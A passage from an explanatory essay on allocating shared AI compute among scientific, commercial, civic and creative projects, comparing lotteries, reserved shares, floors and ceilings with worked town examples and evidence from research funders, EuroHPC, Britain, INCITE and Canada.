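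If the town draws lots because it can't rank strong applications of different kinds, all five unbeaten applications enter the draw. Together they need 125 units. Suppose the town draws names one at a time, gives each project all the units it needs, and skips any that needs more than remain. One time in ten, the three large projects are drawn first and use the whole pool. Otherwise, both civic projects win and the last large project drawn gets nothing.

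| Application | Cost (units) | Draw among close scores | Draw among unbeaten applications | The same, with a criterion for culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 Protein model | 40 | 100% | 70% | 61% |
| S2 Climate model | 30 | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| C1 Factory-inspection start-up | 30 | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| C2 Retail chatbot | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| V1 Benefits-advice assistant | 15 | 0% | 90% | 80% |
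| V2 Flood-warning tool | 10 | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| A1 Dialect theatre archive | 10 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| A2 Youth film workshop | 5 | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The creative projects stay out of the first draw among unbeaten applications, though they might still receive leftover units. When the protein model receives no compute, 15 units remain, which is exactly what the archive and the workshop need. The last column restores the criterion for cultural value. Both creative projects are then unbeaten, so seven applications compete. The choice of criteria therefore still determines which applications enter the draw, but the town no longer has to decide how much weight to give cultural value.

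Small projects do well in this draw because they fit into whatever space is left. The protein team would again gain by splitting its request, this time because it would have four tickets instead of one. The UK's open call lets each person lead only one application but sets no limit for organisations, so a large university can hold dozens of tickets while an independent archive holds one.

Many funders use a simpler design, in which every application above a quality threshold has an equal chance in the draw. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council among them. It criticizes this design because a weaker proposal can win while a clearly stronger one loses. If the town drew among all eight applications, the retail chatbot could get its hours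 while the start-up, which beats it on every criterion, got none. Restricting the draw to unbeaten applications would exclude the chatbot.

### What research funders have found

Nobody has published results from a lottery for compute, but several research funders have them for money.

#### How much the draw decides

In New Zealand the panel still makes most of the decisions. Three reviewers read each anonymous six-page application and answer yes or no on whether the idea could transform its field and whether it is workable. Applications with two yes votes enter the pool. Staff then give each of these a random number in a spreadsheet and fund them in numerical order until the money runs out.

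| Explorer Grants, 2013–2019 | Applications |
|---|---|
| Received | 394 |
| Declined by the panel | 308 |
| Entered the pool and lost | 30 |
| Entered the pool and won | 56 |

The panels declined 78 per cent of applications, and the rest had a 65 per cent chance of a grant. In 2016 and 2018 every application that passed the panel got a grant, so the draw made no difference. Nearly half of the applications that lost in the draw did so in its first year, when 17 were entered for three grants.

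The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, leaves much more to the draw. Since 2022 its Fellows have checked applications for small research grants against a quality threshold, and every one that passes has gone into a draw. About 60 per cent pass in each round, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). SmartyGrants' *Grants go random to beat bias* gives an overall success rate of 27 per cent, which implies that an application in the draw had slightly less than an even chance.

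#### Who applies and who wins

Applications to the British Academy's scheme rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. Applicants of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13 to 19 per cent of all applicants, and from 11 to 17 per cent of award winners. Black and Black British applicants' share of applications rose from 3 to 4 per cent, and their share of awards from 2 to 3 per cent.

Some of that growth could reflect a general rise in applications for research money. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, accounted for this by comparing the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowship programmes, before and after the change. They still found about 500 extra applicants a year, and the rise was disproportionately large among Asian and British Asian researchers.

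The draw seems to have changed the awards mainly by changing who applied. Asian applicants' share of awards is two percentage points below their share of applications, as it was before the draw was introduced. A fair draw could produce such a gap only by luck, so any real gap arises at the threshold, where Fellows still judge. This may somewhat encourage an owner of compute who worries about people who never apply. The Academy's head of research awards told SmartyGrants that the draw had attracted people who had perhaps ruled themselves out before.

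A German foundation for innovation in higher education has tried drawing lots before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) evaluates its 2024 round, in which 5,792 eligible applicants sent a summary of at most 1,500 characters. The foundation drew 500 of them to write full proposals, received 461, and funded 152 after peer review. Women made up 45 per cent of applicants and 47 per cent of winners, compared with 41 and 38 per cent in 2022. However, the 2022 round took applications in order of arrival, which may have put off people with less free time, so the comparison doesn't show how a draw differs from ordinary peer review.

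#### Time saved

Drawing lots has mostly not saved applicants the expected time where reviewers still read full applications. In New Zealand, applicants still had to persuade a panel before entering the draw, and 75 per cent of those surveyed said the draw made no difference to the time they spent applying. The median time was ten days.

Panels probably save more time. The UK Metascience Unit, which tests ways of funding research, argues that reviewers who disagree about applications near the cutoff can leave the decision to chance instead of debating it. That is plausible, but the argument is based on how panels work and doesn't include a count of hours saved.

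Drawing before review saves the most because most applicants never write a proposal. Luebber and colleagues put the cost of the 2024 round, including everyone's working time, at €4.2 million, against €13.1 million for a conventional competition. The second figure comes from a simulation based on what applicants said they would have done. A compute pool would save less, because its applications are often only a few pages long.

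#### What applicants and reviewers think

Liu and colleagues received answers from 126 of the 325 New Zealand applicants they contacted. Sixty-three per cent accepted the draw for Explorer Grants and 25 per cent didn't, while 40 per cent favoured extending it to other grants and 37 per cent opposed this. Winners were more likely to approve (78 per cent) than applicants the panel had declined (44 per cent). Only five people who had lost in the draw replied, too few to show how people feel about losing by lot.

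In Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the British Academy's chief executive said that rejected applicants accept the result more readily than before. This is the funder's own impression, but it makes sense, because applicants who pass the threshold and lose the draw know that their work was good enough.

In Germany, 50 per cent of applicants preferred holding the draw before review and 48 per cent the conventional method. Applicants liked the smaller workload, but only 35 per cent thought the draw was fairer, and a quarter expected it to fund better projects. Reviewers favoured the draw 49 to 45.

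The Volkswagen Foundation, also in Germany, adopted lotteries for unconventional research ideas. It has also tried letting applicants review one another, in a programme called Open Up, and UKRI (2025) describes the results of that review as positive. Those results give some support to the British method of review, but they don't measure the effects of the foundation's lotteries.

### What a draw does for a small group

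Suppose 20 equally good applications compete for 10 awards of the same size, and two of them are creative. A draw gives each one an even chance. The chance that the first creative application loses is 10/20, and if it does, 9 of the other 19 applications also lose, so the chance that neither wins is

10/20 × 9/19 = 90/380, or about 24 per cent.

In the draw, there is a 24 per cent chance that both creative applications win, the same chance that both lose, and a 53 per cent chance that exactly one wins. If the owner instead ranks the applications on criteria that put both creative ones in the lower half, they lose this year, and similar applications will lose every year that the criteria stay the same. With a yearly draw, the chance that creative work gets nothing for three years running is about 1 per cent.

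A draw protects a group less well the fewer applications it has.

| Creative applications among the 20 | Chance that none wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 4% |

The owner can remove the risk that neither creative project wins by holding two draws, one between the two creative applications for a single award and another among the other 18 for the remaining nine. Every applicant still has an even chance, but the two creative projects can no longer both win. The chances stay even because the creative group makes up a tenth of the applications and receives a tenth of the awards. If the group had only one application, guaranteeing it an award would cut everyone else's chance to 9 in 19.

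These figures assume that the creative applications reach the draw. If scientists review them and put both in the bottom tier, neither can win. A draw before review avoids that, but it gives a small group a much lower chance. In the German round, two applicants from the same small field would have had an 83 per cent chance of both missing the first draw.

### Arbitrary, wasteful or too inviting

An applicant who loses a draw may feel that the owner has refused to decide, and one New Zealand respondent asked why the Council didn't just use the ranking. But when reviewers are unreliable, rankings near the cutoff also depend partly on chance, because another panel might have reversed them. Fang and Casadevall, quoted by Heyard and colleagues, called the usual system "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". A real draw at least gives equal applications equal chances, and friends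 on the panel can't improve an applicant's odds.

When neither of two applications is better, the owner has no reason to prefer the winner, whether or not lots are drawn. A draw therefore suits cases where residents have made no commitment, such as one to their dialect, that would be a reason to prefer one application.

The draw can also be arbitrary in ways its designers didn't intend. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example with eight proposals and two awards. The best proposal wins outright and the next two draw for the other award. If one reviewer raises the fourth proposal's score by one point, it joins the draw. Its chance rises from zero to a third, and the other two proposals' chances fall from a half to a third. Using real reviews from two AI conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, Goldberg and colleagues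 found that a one-point change in one review could move an applicant's chance by more than 0.3. Britain's three tiers have similar cutoffs.

Their alternative makes the chance rise steadily with the score:

chance = *w* × score + *b*, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1

The owner chooses *w*, and *b* is then set so that the chances add up to the number of awards. In their example, four candidates compete for two awards, with *w* = 2 and *b* = −0.6. A candidate who scores 0.4 out of 1 has a 20 per cent chance, and one who scores 0.7 has an 80 per cent chance. The strongest candidate always wins and the weakest never does. A large *w* gives nearly the same result as a plain ranking, and a small one gives all candidates nearly equal chances.

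This rule answers the objection that draws discard information, at least when the scores measure one thing. The archive's 4.3 and the protein model's 6.8 are composite scores that combine different things, and the gap between them comes partly from the weights. If the town turned those scores into chances, it would again be applying an exchange rate between research and public benefit, though in a softer form. It makes more sense to let chances rise with scores within a kind of use, where scores are comparable, and to keep chances equal between kinds. Goldberg and colleagues also assume a fixed number of awards, so the rule would need to be adapted for a pool with requests of very different sizes.

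Critics' last complaint is that a lottery invites weak applications, because anyone might get lucky. The British Academy's experience is mildly reassuring. Applications rose by about 70 per cent after it introduced a lottery in 2022, but the share that passed the threshold held at around 60 per cent in every round. The Academy hasn't published a comparable share for earlier years, so average quality may have dropped when the lottery began. In Germany, where the first stage asks applicants for almost nothing, reviewers found the full proposals about as good as they had expected.

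More applicants still mean a lower chance for each and more applications to read. If the money stays the same, a 70 per cent rise in applications cuts each applicant's chance by about 40 per cent. Distributed review handles the extra reading because every new applicant also reviews other applications. But everyone who applies has to do the same amount of reviewing, so if a town copied the British rules, volunteers at a film workshop would have to write 250 words on a protein model.

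## Reserving part of the pool for each kind of use

If a town sets aside hours for creative projects before anyone applies, the film workshop competes only with other creative projects and never has to review a proposal for a protein model. The town can choose among the creative projects by score, vote or draw, but it has to decide in advance how many hours each kind of use should get.

### Floors, ceilings and the open remainder

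A floor guarantees a minimum. If creative projects have a floor of 10 units, they receive at least that much as long as enough good ones apply and fit, even if they would have ranked far below projects in medicine or retail. A ceiling sets a maximum but guarantees nothing, so firms with a ceiling of 30 per cent of the pool could still receive no hours. Everyone competes for the open remainder, the part the floors don't cover.

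Ceilings help small users only by limiting large ones, and the hours this frees can go to another large user. If the town ranks its eight applications by the first set of weights (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) and limits science to 40 units, commerce gets 50, civic use gets 10 and creative use still gets nothing.

Requests rarely match the shares exactly, so the town also needs a rule for unused hours. It can leave the chips idle in case a late applicant appears, or release the hours to everyone on a fixed date. If the date is early, a theatre group that hears about the pool in spring may find its share gone, but a late date leaves too little time for a long training run. The town could also lend the hours to another kind of use and return them next year.

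### The reserve algorithm

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez studied how to ration ventilators and vaccines. Many guidelines gave each patient a single score, so planners had to convert aims as different as saving the most lives and protecting health workers into points on one scale. In *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (2020), the four proposed dividing the supply into categories instead, each with its own order of priority. For compute awards of equal size, the method works like this:

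1. Divide the awards into shares, such as one for each kind of use and one open to all.
2. Rank the eligible applications separately for each share.
3. Take the shares in a fixed order. In each one, fund the highest-ranked applications that haven't already won, until the share is full or no eligible applications remain.
4. Release any awards left over.

The order in step 3 affects who wins. Suppose 20 applications compete for 10 equal awards, with three awards reserved for creative projects. The five creative applications rank 2nd, 9th, 12th, 14th and 17th overall.

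| Rule | Creative applications that win |
|---|---|
| No reserved awards | 2nd, 9th |
| Reserved awards filled first | 2nd, 9th, 12th |
| Open awards filled first | 2nd, 9th, 12th, 14th |

If the town fills the reserved awards first, the 2nd-ranked application takes one of them, although it would have won anyway. If the town fills the open awards first, that application wins an open one, and all three reserved awards go to creative projects that did not win open awards. Filling the reserved awards first therefore guarantees creative work three awards in total, while filling them last guarantees it three in addition to any it wins in open competition. Reserving four awards and filling them first would produce the same ten winners as reserving three and filling them last. Pathak and colleagues proved that, in general, filling a share earlier never makes it easier to get into.

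Boston once reserved half the places at each public school for children who lived within walking distance. Umut Dur, Scott Kominers, Pathak and Sönmez found in *Reserve Design* (2018) that the order in which the city filled places had unintentionally undermined the policy, because many reserved places went to local children who would have won open places anyway. The city dropped the reserve after this became public.

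Pathak and colleagues also set three conditions for a fair result. Only eligible people receive a unit, no unit goes unused while an eligible person has none, and nobody loses to someone with lower priority in the same category. They proved that a result meets these conditions exactly when it can be described by a list of cutoffs, one for each category, where anyone who clears a cutoff they are eligible for gets a unit. A theatre group that was turned down could therefore see how far it fell below the cutoffs for the creative share and the open share. But the proof assumes that each patient needs one ventilator, while the town's applicants need between 5 and 40 units.

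### Reserved shares in the example pool

Suppose the town reserves 40 units for science, 20 for commerce, 20 for civic use and 10 for creative use, and leaves 10 open. It ranks applications by the first set of weights, fills the reserved shares first and releases any reserved units left over.

| Share | Units available | Funded | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 40 | S1 Protein model (40) | 0 |
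| Commercial | 20 | C2 Retail chatbot (20) | 0 |
| Civic | 20 | V2 Flood-warning tool (10) | 10 |
| Creative | 10 | A1 Dialect theatre archive (10) | 0 |
| Open remainder and released units | 20 | V1 Benefits-advice assistant (15), A2 Youth film workshop (5) | 0 |

The climate model and the factory-inspection start-up, which rank second and third overall, get nothing. The climate model loses the scientific share to the protein model and is too large for the 20 open units. The start-up scores better than the chatbot on every criterion and loses to it only because it needs 30 units and the commercial share has 20. Its loss breaks the rule that no applicant should lose to a lower-ranked rival in the same share.

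The benefits assistant gets compute only because the town releases unused units. If the civic share's last 10 units stayed reserved, the assistant would get none and 15 units would go idle. If the town filled the open remainder first, the assistant would get compute even without that release, because the flood-warning tool would draw from the remainder and leave the whole civic share free.

To estimate how much good the town loses by reserving shares, it can multiply each winner's units by its composite score and add up the results. This assumes that a unit given to an application that scores 6 does twice as much good as a unit given to an application that scores 3.

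| Method | Scientific | Commercial | Civic | Creative | Units × score, first weights | Units × score, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ranking, first weights | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 653 | 532 |
| Reserved shares | 40 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 544 | 524 |
| Reserved shares, with top-ups from the open remainder | 40 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 567 | 494 |
| Ceilings of 40 for science and 30 for commerce | 40 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 594 | 546 |

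Reserving shares lowers the total by 17 per cent under the first weights, but by less than 2 per cent under the second (0.2, 0.2 and 0.6). An official who says that reserving shares loses a sixth of the pool's value is therefore relying on the first weights, and the town has no way to show that they are right.

However, the reserved shares have a lower total on both scales than the earlier ranking by the second weights, which reached 597 and 582 by funding both scientific projects, both civic ones and the film workshop. That ranking gives commerce nothing, so a town that wants every kind of use to get something has to accept a lower total.

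Two changes to the rules would let the start-up win. The town could allow an application to top up its share from the open remainder. The start-up would then replace the chatbot, and the benefits assistant would lose. Or the town could drop the floors and limit science to 40 units and commerce to 30. Those two ceilings would do better than the reserved shares on both totals, and every kind of use would get some hours. But the only creative project that fits in the last 5 units is the film workshop. Theatre and film specialists had judged it too weak to fund, and had approved the archive.

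Reserved shares can also protect weak projects. The specialists had also rejected the chatbot, yet it and the workshop together get 25 units from the reserved shares. If the town refused both, the commercial share would return to the open remainder, where the climate model would take 30 units, leaving science with 70 units and commerce with none. When few applicants are good enough, the town can't both guarantee hours to a kind of use and insist on a minimum standard.

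### Shares in real pools

#### EuroHPC

EuroHPC controls 35 to 50 per cent of the time on each machine it helps to pay for, with larger shares on larger machines, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The host countries divide the rest. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) caps industrial AI at 30 per cent of EuroHPC's share and AI for science at 25 per cent. That leaves at least 45 per cent of EuroHPC's share for other work, including conventional simulations. On a machine where EuroHPC holds half the time, the two caps come to 15 and 12.5 per cent of the whole.

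These percentages probably still apply. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), a March slide deck, describes the same two tracks without figures. IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide by a Czech computing centre, lists both as open.

Small industrial requests don't compete on merit. According to Wood's *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, a "Playground" award is 5,000 GPU-hours and a "Fast Lane" award is between 10,000 and 50,000. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) explains that staff check Playground applications for eligibility and technical soundness, then approve them in order of arrival within two working days. Only requests above 50,000 GPU-hours go to a panel of experts.

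Allocating compute first come, first served avoids comparing unlike goods. This does no harm while hours are plentiful, but when they run short it favors applicants who heard about the call early. Even the science track in EuroHPC JU (2025) makes awards in order of arrival, after experts review the proposals. In both tracks, winners of certain EU grants have priority and skip the evaluation.

The 30 per cent ceiling applies to free access for small and medium-sized firms. Larger firms usually pay, according to *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, a guide from the Finnish supercomputer LUMI. The 2021 regulation, published by EUR-Lex, limits commercial use to 20 per cent of EuroHPC's time on each machine and requires market prices for it.

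Firms may never reach these limits. Interface's *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025) judged the centres better suited to research than to commercial work. Universities and research institutes dominate the groups that run them, and only three of the first thirteen centres connect start-ups with funders or a wider system of grants. If few firms apply, a larger ceiling won't help them, and a floor would mostly create the town's problem of what to do with unused time.

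The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) requires that the planned gigafactories have computing resources reserved, with guaranteed availability, for research and innovation projects that the EU funds. It doesn't specify how much. The EU will pay for at most 17 per cent of a gigafactory's computing equipment and receive computing time in proportion, so the reserved amount can be at most about a sixth of the total.

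The same regulation obliges EuroHPC's board to correct any significant imbalance between types of user, measured against demand. This duty is useful, but recorded demand leaves out groups that gave up applying.

#### Britain

The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, divides the AI Research Resource into three tracks. A general track serves short projects from public bodies, universities and firms, and a second runs calls for research on national priorities. The third gives dedicated access to the government's Sovereign AI Unit, which backs start-ups, and to the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers. Each body decides who uses its hours.

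Only the third track carries a guarantee, and the roadmap gives no percentage for any track. The UK government's open call gives some idea of the second track's scale. It offered 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could deliver in a year. Applicants had to choose between that call and the Sovereign AI route. According to the University of Bristol, the first companies to receive hours through Sovereign AI included a maker of coding assistants and a firm that designs microbes.

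One of DSIT's principles is "Inclusivity, but not equality." Anyone may apply, but DSIT refuses to spread capacity thinly and prefers "big bets over small wins". That preference makes sense for large training runs, but it is a poor reason to refuse small requests. One per cent of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity is about 477,000 GPU-hours, enough for 95 projects the size of the film workshop.

#### INCITE and Canada

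OLCF reports that the US programme INCITE reserves 10 per cent of its available time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate. Fourteen of the 75 projects for 2026 came through this track. If they used exactly 10 per cent of the hours, their awards were on average about half the size of the others. INCITE allocates only 60 per cent of the machines' time, so the track covers about 6 per cent of the total. OLCF's announcement doesn't explain whether an early-career researcher who would have won in open competition counts towards the 10 per cent. As in Boston, how much the track adds depends on this rule.

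Canada reserves some compute time for researchers who don't enter its competition. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2022) described a target of 20 per cent for its Rapid Access Service, which lets researchers use modest amounts of compute as soon as they have an account. The target was only approximate, since the competition awarded 79 per cent of the GPU time on one machine that year and 54 per cent on another. In 2025 it left 30 per cent unawarded, well above the target.

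The Rapid Access Service matters because most researchers don't compete. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada counted more than 5,800 Canadian researchers using the national machines in January 2025, more than eight times the number of projects in that year's competition. Users without an award aren't guaranteed any amount, but many groups that kept short jobs in the queue and tolerated delays managed to use as much as the smallest award would have given them. The arrangement continues, and SHARCNET, a computing network of Ontario universities, described the competition that closed in November 2026 as a way to get more than the service offers.

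| Scheme | Who benefits | Size | Type of share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC, industrial AI | Mostly small firms | Up to 30% of EuroHPC's time | Ceiling |
| EuroHPC, AI for science | Researchers and public bodies | Up to 25% of EuroHPC's time | Ceiling |
| EU gigafactories | EU-funded research and innovation | Not specified | Floor |
| Britain, dedicated tracks | Sovereign AI Unit, AI Security Institute | Not specified | Floor |
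| INCITE, early-career track | Researchers within ten years of a doctorate | 10% of INCITE's time | Commitment |
| Canada, Rapid Access Service | Researchers without an award | 20% in 2022 | Target |

### Hours for civic and creative use

None of these schemes reserves hours specifically for civic or creative use. EuroHPC JU names education, arts and culture together as one of its strategic sectors, and Wood lists culture, media and the public sector among the more than thirty sectors that the AI factories serve, but being listed does not entitle a sector to any hours.

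The rules on who can apply matter more. Only industry can use the industrial track, while the science track is for universities, research institutes, public authorities and some firms, according to EuroHPC JU. A council could probably apply for compute for the flood-warning tool if it presented the work as research. A volunteer-run archive would need a university or a council to apply on its behalf. The film workshop wants 5,000 hours, the size of a Playground award, but it isn't eligible because it isn't a business.

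The closest things to civic shares belong to official bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute has its guaranteed track. In October 2026, EuroHPC JU's board chose Destination Earth, an EU project that simulates the planet's climate and extreme weather, to receive computing time in 2027 and 2028. By Wood's figures, the project used about 4.2 million node-hours on GPU machines between 2023 and 2025. The institute and the project both serve the public, and neither had to compete openly for time against projects such as protein models. Governments will evidently reserve compute for a public purpose when one of their own institutions asks for it.

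Banodoco gives artists free compute hours, but these come from a separate pool for art, so the pool's owner never has to weigh a film against a vaccine.

### Worldview diversification

Charitable funders also divide money among unlike goods. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, supports causes as different as global health, farm animal welfare and the safety of advanced AI. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained why in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs that leads someone to favour one kind of giving. Someone who believes that a hen's suffering matters nearly as much as a person's, for example, will put farm reforms far ahead of most health programmes. Karnofsky proposed putting substantial resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible, rather than staking everything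 on its best guess.

One reason to divide funding among causes is diminishing returns. The first grants in a neglected field can achieve a great deal, and later ones usually achieve less, so a large funder that put everything into one cause would soon be paying for its weaker opportunities. Another reason is that people with different worldviews might agree to share the money if they didn't yet know which of them would control it. A funder that works in several fields also builds up expertise it can use if its views change, and has something to offer a wider range of donors.

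The argument about diminishing returns applies to compute. Five units cover the whole film workshop, and 15 units meet all the town's creative requests. The bargain argument applies too, since residents who didn't know whether they would be patients, shopkeepers or theatregoers would probably want some compute for each group. But Karnofsky was writing about doubt over which beliefs are true. The town may be sure that both medicine and theatre matter and still have no rate of exchange between them, so learning more would not help it as it might help the funder.

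Economists would object to fixed shares of any kind. To do the most good, an owner should move hours from wherever the last hour does less to wherever it does more, until the last hour does equal good everywhere:

*g*₁′(*x*₁) = *g*₂′(*x*₂) = *g*₃′(*x*₃) = *g*₄′(*x*₄)

Here *x* is the number of hours a kind of use receives, and *g*′ is the good done by its last hour. Shares set in advance could satisfy this condition only by chance.

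A defender can reply that the equation needs one unit for all four kinds of good, which the town lacks. This answers the objection for a single year, but not for several. Nuño Sempere pointed out in *A Flaw in a Simple Version of Worldview Diversification* (2023) that fixed yearly budgets imply a different exchange rate between causes each year as opportunities change. Some rearrangement of the budgets across years might therefore benefit every cause.

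| Results per unit | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Science (experiments completed) | 2 | 1 |
| Creative use (hours of film restored) | 1 | 2 |

Suppose creative projects give science 5 units of compute this year and take 5 back next year. Science gains 10 experiments this year and loses 5 next year, while creative projects lose 5 hours of film this year and gain 10 next year. Over the two years, science gains 5 experiments and creative projects gain 5 hours of film, and nobody has had to compare experiments with films.

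So a town with reserved shares has a good reason to let fields lend hours to one another, much as Feeding America's food banks can save their currency for a later week. The town would need a forecast of next year's opportunities, which Sempere thinks would take considerable effort to produce. The theatre groups would also have to trust next year's council to repay the loan. Leaving some hours unreserved is a simpler way to get part of the same benefit, because those hours can go to whichever field has an exceptional year.

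### Who sets the percentages

EuroHPC's board consists of the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members. In Britain, ministers and officials decide. The town could instead let residents vote on the shares. Whoever decides can't work out the percentages from the goods themselves, for the same reason that nobody could find the correct weights for a composite score. But setting shares has the advantage of settling the matter once, in public, instead of leaving reviewers to decide case by case.

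Shares set in proportion to requests look neutral, but applicants can distort them by asking for more. In the example pool, this method would give science 44 units, commerce 31, civic use 16 and creative use 9. The start-up's request would fit within the commercial share, but the archive's would exceed the creative share by less than one unit. If the climate team doubled its request to 60 units, the commercial share would shrink to 26 and the start-up would no longer fit, though the climate team would still get nothing.

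### Relabelled projects and projects that fit no share

Once hours depend on a label, applicants will choose labels that improve their chances. Suppose the climate team offers a smaller version of its model that maps flood risk, needs 20 units and counts as civic. With its score of 6.4, it would take the whole civic share. The flood-warning tool would move to the open remainder, and the benefits assistant and the film workshop would lose out. The town would record 30 units of civic use, 20 of them by the climate scientists.

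This isn't necessarily dishonest, since a flood map is useful to residents. The town could ask people who run public services to judge applications for the civic share, so that a strong research plan doesn't count for much there. It could also define shares by facts that staff can check, as INCITE does with the date of a doctorate and EuroHPC with the type of organisation. But these facts are only a rough guide to purpose, since a firm can build a public service and a university can build a shopping app.

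Other projects fit several shares or none. Pathak and colleagues devised "smart reserves", which assign people who qualify for more than one category so that as many reserved units as possible reach the people they were meant for. For example, if the town's scientific share were 50 units and the protein model left 10 of them unused, the town could count the dialect archive as linguistics and fund it with those 10. The creative share would then be free for the film workshop. If the archive counted as creative work instead, it would use up that share, and the workshop would depend on the open remainder.

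A project that fits none of the reserved categories, such as a court interpreter's glossary or a gardening club's plant identifier, can only compete for the unreserved units. A town that reserves 90 of its 100 units assumes it has already thought of nearly every good use. That seems a poor assumption for AI, where new uses appear every few months. Leaving more units unreserved would be safer, even though the strongest applicants will usually win them.

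### Shares that outlive their reasons

People come to rely on a share and will defend it after its purpose has gone. EuroHPC's 20 per cent limit on commercial use dates from 2021, before the AI factories existed. The regulation lets the board adjust the time for each category of user after monitoring it, but it doesn't require a review by any particular date. The town could give every share an end date, so that the council has to vote to keep it.

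To vote sensibly, the council would need the figures that help detect crowding out, and the number of unused units the town released from each share. If specialists keep approving creative projects that then fail to get compute, the creative share is probably too small. If hours in that share go unused for three years, it may be too large, or theatre groups may not know it exists, so the town should ask them before cutting it.

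A floor can also unintentionally become a ceiling. Reviewers of the open units may pass over a good theatre project because theatre "has its own money", and creative use would then get only its 10 units. The town can check by counting how many open units go to creative projects. If the number falls after the town introduces the floor, even though good applications keep arriving, the floor may be depriving theatre groups of hours they would otherwise have won.
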